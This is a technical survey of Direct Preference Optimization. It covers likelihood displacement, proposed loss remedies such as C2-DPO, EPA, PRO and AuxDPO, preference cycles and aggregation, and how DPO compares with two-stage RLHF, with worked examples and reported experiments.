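A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token also has a list of numbers, its unembedding. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. When the answers are single tokens, a DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

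A toy example with two numbers per token shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first number measures how negative the word is, and "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negative words. One step in this direction changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 before the step, they are 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46 after it. The update widens the score margin of "No" over "Never", as the loss rewards, but it also more than quadruples the probability of "Yes".

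For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, barely predicted these changes.

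In their most worrying experiment, the researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refuse most unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt and labelled a refusal as the better answer whenever a pair contained one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs still cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

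Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than the common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss. The models were small and were trained only on unsafe prompts, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where displacement is probably often benign. The narrower practical lesson is that a pair of near-identical answers is risky training data for DPO, even when its label is right.

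Asadi and colleagues look for the cause in the objective instead. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each of these answers then contributes −β·p·log(p/p_ref), where p is its probability and p_ref its reference probability. This is largest at p = p_ref/e, about 37% of the reference probability, so the objective gives a bonus for lowering an answer's probability to that level. They prove that every answer in the dataset ends at or below this level unless its reward is higher than that of every answer outside the dataset. The usual penalty gives no such bonus, because it also covers the answers that receive the lost probability.

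The proof is suggestive but doesn't fully explain the fall. The DPO loss is the same whether the log-probabilities of the two answers rise or fall by the same amount, so the direction must come from the network, as Razin and colleagues argue. The missing penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. When Asadi and colleagues sampled new answers after training, policies trained with a larger β had still stayed closer to the reference.

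### A higher reward is not a likelier answer

In the previous section's example with β = 10, the best policy still gave answer A most often, although A had the lowest implicit reward. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of real models, which is the share of preference pairs where the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Well-known open models of the time, including Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with several raters per pair, these four scored between 40% and 42%. Part of the reason is length, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability and people tend to choose longer answers. After adjusting for length, the scores were 53% or 54%, which is still close to guessing.

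Chen and colleagues also used the raters' votes to calculate what a perfectly trained policy would score. Over a range of values for β, the median score was between 93% and 99% without the length adjustment. This ceiling is probably too high, because the calculation treated a preference as almost certain whenever all the raters of a pair agreed, and agreement among a few people is weak evidence of near-certainty.

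They also trained three models themselves, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the run they describe in most detail, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. But when the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference policy ranked wrongly.

Their Theorem 4.1 explains why corrections are rare. Let c be the log of the reference policy's odds of the rejected answer against the chosen one. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the margin m is at least β·c. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the margin must reach 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference. With c = 50, it must reach 5, or a 99.3% preference. Gaps this large arise easily because the log-probability of a long answer is a sum over hundreds of tokens.

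Some wrong rankings are therefore optimal under the objective. If 73% of people prefer an answer and c is 50, the best policy under the KL penalty still ranks the pair in the wrong order. Two-stage RLHF has the same best policy for the same reward, so it has the same gap, and some of the low-scoring models were trained with RLHF. An explicit reward model's own scores don't have this problem, because they don't depend on a reference policy.

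Ranking accuracy is also a doubtful goal, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. They tracked it alongside the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own answers to a baseline's. Both rose early in training, but once the policy had moved far from the reference, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but later theory supports the same reading. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study how often the policy has shifted the odds, compared with the reference, towards the answer people prefer. They prove that this accuracy is within √2·√ε of the best possible, where ε is the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum. If the excess is 0.005, accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the best possible. They add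 that the guarantee covers only the shift, so the preferred answer may still be the less likely one, and both answers may have become rarer.

### Answers that nobody compared

The previous section's theorem, that each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one policy, assumes we know the reward difference between any two answers. Real data contains only a few comparisons per prompt, and usually just one.

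Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a single finite solution in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) restates it: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If an item never loses, the data fail this condition and, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains, that item's best-fitting score is infinite. The data also fail it if nobody compared the items in one group with those in the other. A constant can then be added to all the scores in either group without changing the fit, just as it can to all the rewards for a single prompt.

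Suppose a prompt has four answers, A to D, each with a reference probability of 0.25, and β = 1. Many annotators have compared A with B and C with D, and in both cases 73% preferred the first. Fitting these labels requires a reward difference of 1 within each pair but does not constrain the rewards of one pair relative to the other.

| Rewards for A, B, C, D | Best policy for A, B, C, D | DPO loss |
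|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.37, 0.13, 0.37, 0.13 | lowest possible |
| 1, 0, 4, 3 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.70, 0.26 | lowest possible |

One policy divides its answers evenly between two pairs, A and B, and C and D, while the other chooses C or D 95% of the time. More labels comparing A with B or C with D cannot distinguish the two policies, but even one comparison of A with C provides some evidence.

Likelihood displacement is the same gap in a smaller group of answers. The chosen and rejected answers have been compared only with each other, so they form a separate connected part of the comparison graph, and training can raise or lower both their likelihoods together.

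An explicit reward model has just as many solutions as DPO's implicit one. In both methods, the same network weights determine the reward for every answer, so training also assigns rewards to answers that nobody compared, but the labels don't determine what those rewards are. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* mentions ridge regularisation, a penalty on large scores, as a way to guarantee a unique solution, though the choice of solution then rests on an assumption rather than on evidence.

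Hong and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry model adequate for ordinary reward models but flawed for implicit ones, and they propose an alternative. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the consequences. Two-stage training generates answers and scores them, so developers can notice a badly scored answer and collect a label for it. DPO on a fixed dataset generates no answers, so developers may not notice a problem until they see the finished model's output.

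### Losses that pin down the missing level

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, C2-DPO, adds a second equation. In its best-performing version, the loss has an extra term:

λ · [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]².

The extra term is zero when the two log-ratios cancel, so that the product of the two probabilities is the same as before training. In the example where both probabilities began at 0.2, the only outcome with this product and a ratio of 10 is 0.632 and 0.063. Another version of the term keeps the sum of the probabilities the same and gives 0.364 and 0.036. If the policy satisfies either equation exactly, the probability of the chosen answer must rise and that of the rejected one must fall. The extra term reuses log-probabilities that DPO already computes.

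However, the probabilities of both answers in a pair can need to fall, as with A and B in the previous section's example, where C is better than either. The equations also conflict when a prompt has more than one pair. If the data compares A with B, B with C and A with C, the log-ratios can cancel in all three pairs only if they are all zero, which means the policy has learned nothing. C2-DPO avoids this outcome by using the equation as a mild penalty (λ = 0.0002), which discourages displacement without ruling it out.

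Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with ten random seeds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge on 200 held-out prompts, preferred the answers from all four versions of C2-DPO to those from DPO. C2-DPO also did better than DPO with a 13-billion-parameter model and on summaries of Reddit posts. The results show that the penalty helps on ordinary data, but not how close the resulting policy is to the optimum of the RLHF objective.

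Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, find the missing level by splitting the DPO loss in two. Because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(m) = −m/2 − ½·[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The term −m/2 pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The rest of the loss is the same whichever answer won and is smallest at m = 0, so it holds the policy near the reference. Since this part doesn't depend on the label, it can also be used on unlabelled pairs. Guo and colleagues apply it to pairs drawn from all possible answers, which ties the labelled answers to the unlabelled ones. If a best policy exists, it gives every unlabelled answer the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Labelled answers end above that ratio if they win more often than they lose, and below it if they lose more often.

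Going through all possible answers is impossible, so PRO treats the unlabelled ones as a single answer whose probability is 1 minus the total of the labelled ones. This preserves the protection for labelled answers but doesn't control how the remaining probability is divided among the unlabelled ones. In the reported experiments, PRO did about as well as DPO or better.

Energy preference alignment (EPA) replaces the Bradley–Terry model. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2024; ICML 2025), Hong, Zhang and colleagues assume that the probability that people would prefer answer y to every other possible answer to prompt x equals exp r(x, y) divided by the sum of exp r(x, y′) over all answers y′. Because the sum includes every answer, shifting the rewards of one group of answers relative to the rest changes the probabilities.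 They prove that the best-fitting implicit reward is unique and differs from the true reward only by a function of the prompt.

The sum again has too many terms to compute. EPA approximates it with the chosen answer, the rejected answer and a few answers to other prompts in the same training batch, which are almost certainly bad answers to this prompt. Without these mismatched answers, the EPA loss is the DPO loss. Hong and colleagues had noticed that DPO gives mismatched answers implicit rewards not much lower than those of rejected answers, although people would find the mismatched answers far worse.

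They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

| Loss | Mismatched answers per pair | Win rate | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 1 | 21.1% | 7.29 |
| EPA | 2 | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| EPA | 6 | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 0 | 22.3% | 7.67 |
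| EPA with a constant margin | varies | 23.0% | 7.68 |

In theory, more negatives should give a better approximation, but with one rejected answer per prompt, using six mismatched answers did worse on AlpacaEval than using one, and slightly worse than plain DPO. A far simpler change, adding a constant to the rejected answer's reward, improved on DPO by more than the best plain EPA setting did. When both losses included this change, EPA led by less than one point. EPA also needs more memory and computation. Mismatched answers do seem to help, but the experiments give little evidence that the improvement comes from having a unique solution.

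## Preferences that no single score can express

The previous section dealt with labels that many rewards fit equally well, but some preferences can't be fitted by any reward. More labels don't help, because the assumption that preferences come from differences between scores is wrong in these cases.

### The triangle condition

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B). If we add up the log-odds around three answers, every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

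[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Any two of the preferences therefore fix the third. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Each preference has odds of 7 to 3, so the odds of A against C must be 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%. If only 70% actually prefer A to C, the preferences still rank A first, B second and C third, but no set of scores can produce all three percentages. When annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry fit predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C.

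Conversely, Wills and colleagues show that a score exists if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle. To construct it, they pick any one answer as a reference and set every other answer's score to its log-odds against that answer. DPO's implicit reward is a score of this kind, so the condition applies to it just as it does to an explicit reward model.

### Cycles and pooled annotators

The condition fails more severely when preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. A policy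 that minimised the DPO loss on these labels would keep the reference policy's odds between the three answers.

This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. Three equal groups with the firm rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce exactly these figures, a paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

Two groups are enough to produce preferences that no single score can express, if one group feels more strongly than the other. In the table, each group follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and the last column shows their pooled labels.

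| | Group 1 (40% of people) | Group 2 (60% of people) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for A, B, C | 10, 5, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | no scores fit |
| Prefer A to B | 99.3% | 26.9% | 55.9% |
| Prefer B to C | 99.3% | 26.9% | 55.9% |
| Prefer A to C | over 99.9% | 11.9% | 47.2% |

The pooled majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A because the logistic curve flattens. Group 1 is already almost unanimous when the answers are one step apart, so its vote barely changes when they are two steps apart. Group 2's vote against the first answer rises from 73% to 88%, which is enough to reverse the majority.

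The best-fitting scores put A ahead of C by just 0.08, but averaging the two groups' own rewards would put A ahead by 2.8. The labels can't show this larger lead because a vote looks the same however much the voter cares.

It's harder to say how often real preferences form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles become almost certain in large problems under a random model of preferences. But real annotators tend to agree about which answers are terrible, and a single cycle among many answers may do little harm.

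### How much the misfit costs

Wills and colleagues measure the misfit with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For three answers drawn independently to the same prompt, it takes the sum of the true log-odds f* around the triangle, squares it and averages the result:

I(f*) = E[(f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁))²].

Squaring stops positive and negative sums from cancelling. The quantity I(f*) is provably zero exactly when some score reproduces the preferences (ignoring cases with probability zero).

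Triangle-curl also limits the excess loss of the best possible score, which is the difference between its average loss and that of an ideal predictor that can choose each pair's probability separately. Wills and colleagues prove that this excess is at most I(f*)/24. They score each answer by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn answer. The differences between these scores match the true log-odds with a mean squared error of exactly I(f*)/3. Because the logistic loss has limited curvature, the excess loss of this score, and therefore of the best one, is at most an eighth of that error.

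A lower bound of δ²·I(f*)/6 also holds when the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. The table shows both bounds for the examples so far, assuming that the two answers in a pair are independent, uniform draws from A, B and C. A third of the pairs therefore contain the same answer twice and add no excess loss.

| Prefer A to B, B to C, A to C | Sum around the triangle | Triangle-curl | Bounds on excess loss | Lowest excess loss |
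|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 84.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.0015 to 0.0066 | 0.0056 |
| 56%, 56%, 47% (two groups) | 0.59 | 0.076 | 0.0025 to 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| 67%, 67%, 33% | 2.08 | 0.96 | 0.018 to 0.040 | 0.038 |

The upper bound is close to the true value in every row. A single score also fits the weak cycle in the third row better than the orderly preferences in the second. Triangle-curl measures how badly a score fits, not whether the preferences contain a cycle.

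A larger network doesn't remove this error, because it still gives each answer only one number. Wills and colleagues separate three sources of excess loss. The first is a network too small to represent the best score, and this loss shrinks towards zero as depth and width grow. The second is having a finite number of labels. The third, the triangle-curl term, depends only on the preferences, so neither a larger network nor more labels reduces it. By the lower bound, some excess loss remains at any network size if the network's outputs are bounded and the preferences are bounded away from 0% and 100%. A limited policy class can cause a separate misspecification, even when people follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

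Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations can be harmful. They split the excess loss into the part due to information lost when a network can't distinguish two answers and the part due to disagreements that no score can reconcile. A richer representation reduces the first part but exposes more cycles, which can increase the second. They found this pattern in joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, both for explicit rewards and for DPO. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

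If a richer representation contains everything in the simpler one, as their theory assumes, a reward model can ignore the new details and do at least as well as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. The intermediate minimum in that last finding therefore has to come from the way the rewards were fitted or estimated, and isn't in itself a reason to prefer a coarse representation.

Wills and colleagues do not measure triangle-curl on a real preference dataset, and they leave a method of estimating it to future research. Most prompts come with only two answers, and a triangle requires three. An unrestricted score could fit the preferences on such data exactly. The conflict appears only when the network has to generalise to other answers and similar prompts.

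### What the fit recovers instead

Training produces a score even when no score can match all the preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the pairwise logistic loss is a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences. Each divergence measures how far the predicted preference for one pair is from the true one, and the weight is how often that pair appears in the data. The score therefore fits common pairs more closely, which makes it less accurate on rare ones.

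In a cycle, these weights can decide the ranking. Suppose annotators in the two-thirds cycle compare A with C only a tenth as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The best fit then predicts that 63% of people prefer A to B, 63% prefer B to C and 74% prefer A to C, although only 33% actually prefer A to C. If A and B were the rare pair instead, the fit would rank B first and A last, even though people's preferences would be the same.

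Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no score could reproduce them, without changing the best-fitting score. With 131,072 comparisons, the network came about as close to that score as it did on the unaltered data. But its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on the unaltered data.

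Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a score exists. For each prompt, the chosen answer comes from one source and the rejected answer from another, independently of each other. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities, which closely resembles DPO's implicit reward. These labels record only which source wrote an answer, so they are useful only if people prefer that source. Writing the chosen answer by editing the rejected one makes the two dependent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that Bradley–Terry may not hold, although dependent pairs can still satisfy it.

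Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each answer by its average win rate against the others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that this result requires an unrestricted reward function. It adds that the Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, but can order a particular pair against the majority's preference.

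*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first, but three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. This happens even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. Red leads because everyone prefers it to green, which doesn't show whether people prefer it to blue.

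Dong and colleagues cite a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF avoids this reversal and follows pairwise majorities if each comparison has a label from only one evaluator.

### A model for nobody in particular

A model fitted to pooled labels can also produce answers that no annotator wanted. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, each with choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model. The training data recorded which of two temperatures was chosen, but not who chose it. The fitted model generated lukewarm temperatures, which neither person likes.

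Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with sentences. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences (up to 20 tokens) and the other preferred long ones (30 to 50 tokens). A language model trained on the mixed labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models trained on only short or only long text. When the labels came from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. So mixing the annotators caused the problem, and a single score can represent two separate tastes. The loss in this experiment used log-probabilities divided by length, so it isn't direct evidence about standard DPO. They separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on sentences.

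In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility such a fit can lose. In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to Bradley–Terry, with a constant k that sets how reliably the user picks the answer with higher utility. At k = 5, a user picks an answer of utility 1 over an answer of utility 0 99.3% of the time. At this k, when there are many answers and each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited users. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF and DPO guarantee at least 16%, but not the full 39%.

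With such a limit, the worst case for RLHF and DPO gets exponentially worse as k grows. The proof uses three answers. Most users love C, slightly like A and see no value in B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C. A and B both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the minority firmly prefers it, so the fit ranks B above A. The reference policy almost never gives C, and the limit keeps C rare after training. That leaves A and B, and the trained policy favours B even though almost nobody wants it.

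These are worst cases, and the last one arises only when the compared answers are very different from those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the two match. But DPO developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers, so some mismatch is normal. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' theoretical model, with or without the limit. It looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival policy near the reference. It needs no score, because it works directly with the probability that one answer beats another.

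### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues require a reward model only to put answers in the right order, which a score can do even if it gets the probabilities wrong. Their argument assumes that every answer has a true reward, and that annotators are more likely to pick the better answer when the gap in reward is larger. That probability can follow any increasing curve that starts at 50% or above, not only a logistic one.

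Together with the Borda result, this guarantees that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit puts every pair in the right order, given unlimited labels and equal numbers of comparisons. If A has a higher true reward than B, A wins at least as often as B against any third answer and wins more than half of its direct comparisons with B. A therefore has the higher average win rate, so the fit ranks it above B. The 70-70-70 example meets the guarantee's requirements, and its fit does have the right order.

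Cycles don't meet the defence's conditions, since no true reward could produce one. The colour preferences don't meet them either. The true reward would have to rank blue above red and red above green, so people should choose blue over green at least as reliably as they choose red over green. But everyone prefers red to green, while only 60% prefer blue to green. The defence therefore covers annotators who disagree about close calls, but not groups who want different things.

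With limited data, the order also depends on the size of the gap between the two scores. Pukdee and colleagues note that a pair keeps its correct order as long as the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. They trained simple reward models on four public datasets, which ordered between 74% and 82% of held-out pairs correctly. However, the test labels came from another reward model's single score, so the test couldn't reveal preferences that no score can express.

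Wills and colleagues use "contextual preference accuracy" to mean how often a DPO policy shifts the odds towards the answer people prefer, counting unchanged odds as half a match. In the 70-70-70 example, a policy with the best-fitting implicit reward scores 70% on pairs of different answers, which is the maximum because 30% of judgements go the other way. In the two-thirds cycle, the best fit changes no odds and scores 50%. Ranking the answers A, B, C would score 56%, and a predictor that could treat each pair separately would score 67%. So when no score fits, the policy with the lowest loss isn't always the most accurate.

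Contextual preference accuracy does not measure how far the odds have moved, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the model writes better answers. At β = 0.1, a 70% preference should multiply the odds of the preferred answer against the other by about 4,800. In the 70-70-70 example, the fitted scores multiply the odds of A against B by about 320 and those of A against C by about 100,000. If the reference policy favours B over A by 1,000 to 1, the trained policy will still give B more often than A, although multiplying the odds by 4,800 would have made A more likely.

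## When DPO and two-stage training give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues' conclusion that DPO makes the second stage of RLHF unnecessary holds only under conditions that real training never fully meets. The consequences depend on which condition fails.

### The claim and its conditions

If r is the true reward, DPO and two-stage RLHF both end at π*, the best policy for r under the KL penalty, when:

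- people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r;
- the policy class contains π*, and the reward model can express r up to a function of the prompt;
- there are enough labels, and the comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, directly or through a chain;
- training reaches the exact optimum, both in DPO and in each stage of RLHF.

Whether the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences affects whether DPO and two-stage training find the right policy, but not whether they agree with each other. If the preferences form a cycle, for example, an unrestricted reward model and an unrestricted policy fit the same inadequate score and lead to the same policy.

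The methods can also agree when the policy class is limited. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF then have the same set of optimal solutions on a given dataset, provided the reward class matches the policy class, meaning that the reward model can express only rewards whose best policies lie within the policy class. In practice, developers choose the two networks separately, so the classes may not match.

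Real data also seldom meets the condition on comparisons, because most prompts come with a single pair.

### A policy with too little freedom

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* tests the condition on the policy class with a very small example. One prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ:

π_θ(A, B, C) ∝ (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

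Training starts from θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. So no value of θ makes both A and B more likely than C, although both are better than C.

Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C. The true rewards don't have this form, so the best-fitting value of βθ depends on which responses are compared. It is 1 for A with C, −0.5 for A with B, and −2 for B with C. DPO fits a compromise between these values that gives more weight to the more common pairs.

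The table shows the outcome at β = 1 for two datasets whose labels match the Bradley–Terry percentages exactly. The balanced dataset has 10 comparisons for each pair, while the skewed dataset has 50 for A and C and 5 for every other pair. The objective is the average reward minus the KL divergence from the starting policy.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
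| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, skewed data | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, balanced data | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best θ for the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Best unrestricted policy | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

On the skewed data, DPO makes the best answer, B, the rarest and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. This happens when comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of either other pair. A smaller β makes the outcome more extreme. At β = 0.1, the skewed data still gives βθ = 0.40, so θ is 4, and the policy gives A 98% of the time and B about once in 3,000 answers.

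Two-stage RLHF avoids this if its reward model has a separate output for each answer. Such a model learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from either dataset, because it can fit all three percentages exactly. The second stage then gives θ = −1.00. With the right reward, this stage can't lower the average reward, because the policy can always stay at the reference, where the penalty is zero.

None of the usual remedies for DPO would help here. The labels are correct, adding more in the same proportions would give the same θ, and the result doesn't depend on the optimiser. The reference policy also gives every answer a reasonable probability, so rare answers aren't the cause of the failure.

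The reward model in this comparison is less restricted than the policy. If it could express only multiples of (1, −1, 0), it would also learn 0.40 times that pattern, and the second stage would reproduce DPO's policy. The example therefore shows a drawback of using a limited policy as the reward model, rather than a general advantage of two-stage training. The example's policy also has only one parameter for three answers, while a language model has billions and can fit almost any set of training pairs. The limits of a real policy class are more likely to matter when one set of weights has to serve many prompts.

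### Extra variables during training

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer. Without a restriction, δ could explain all the labels by itself and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only changes in reward that wouldn't affect the second stage of RLHF, at least for small movements away from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the condition is

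Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · δ(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_ref(y|x) = 0.

In the example, the policy can only raise A by lowering B, and vice versa, so a bonus shared by A and B doesn't change which way θ should move. The condition therefore reduces to δ(A) = δ(B). With θ = −0.5 and a shared bonus of 1.5, the rewards are −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for A, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for B and 0 for C. These rewards fit every label percentage, so the pair counts no longer matter, and AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 on both datasets, with an average reward of 1.20.

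This is better than DPO on either dataset but still only halfway to θ = −1.00. AuxDPO relies on a linear approximation that becomes accurate as β grows and the policy stays close to the reference. The approximation is already rough at β = 1, and developers commonly use β = 0.1. In this example, the inaccuracy does little harm at β = 0.1 because AuxDPO gives B 99% of the time, which is close to the best available policy.

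The language-model experiments used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. AuxDPO also did better than DPO at favouring the chosen answer in RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs.

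These gains are large, but the theory may not explain them. A dataset of n pairs has 2n answers, and full fine-tuning adjusts far more weights than that. The gradients of the 2n answers are then probably linearly independent, so the only exact solution of the condition on the training data is δ = 0, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, AuxDPO instead applies the condition as a penalty within each batch and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. The entries of δ may help just by giving each training pair some slack.

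The experiments with fewer trainable weights fit the theory better: AuxDPO had a clear lead when training changed only the last block of the network or a small adapter inside it. No language-model experiment included two-stage RLHF, so it's unclear whether AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it. In the 8-billion-parameter run, AuxDPO also reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the graphics processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

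### Whether the reward model or the policy is the weaker one

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when either network is too limited. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty and assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express π*? | Outcome |
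|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds π*; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both express the same rewards | Both methods do equally well |
| No | No, and one expresses more rewards than the other | Either method can win |

The example with A, B and C belongs in the second row. The third row shows that a separate reward model can also be a disadvantage, since the policy is never trained directly on the labels and can't correct the reward model's mistakes. Reward models are commonly smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as its reward model.

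Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which trains on new pairs drawn from the current policy. In the fourth row, it can beat both other methods because it fits the reward more closely on the policy's current answers. In the second row, it can still fall short of RLHF, because new pairs change the weights in DPO's compromise but don't widen the range of policies the model can represent.

Even when both networks can represent the functions they need, a reward can be easier to learn than the corresponding policy. A language model has to choose the first token of an answer before it knows how the answer will end. Suppose β = 1 and the first token has no reward, but a good ending has a reward of 2 and a bad one 0. If the reference policy follows this token with a good ending 10% of the time, the token's value to the policy is log(0.1·e² + 0.9), or 0.49. If good endings follow half of the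 time, it is 1.43. An explicit reward model can leave the first token at 0 and reward the ending, but a DPO-trained policy has to learn how often the reference policy reaches a good ending from each beginning.

Shi and colleagues prove this for answers of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, with k much smaller than d, and both methods are given the second token's value. With n labels, a reward model that favours solutions with few features has an error of at most about √(k·log d/n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these bounds are about 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

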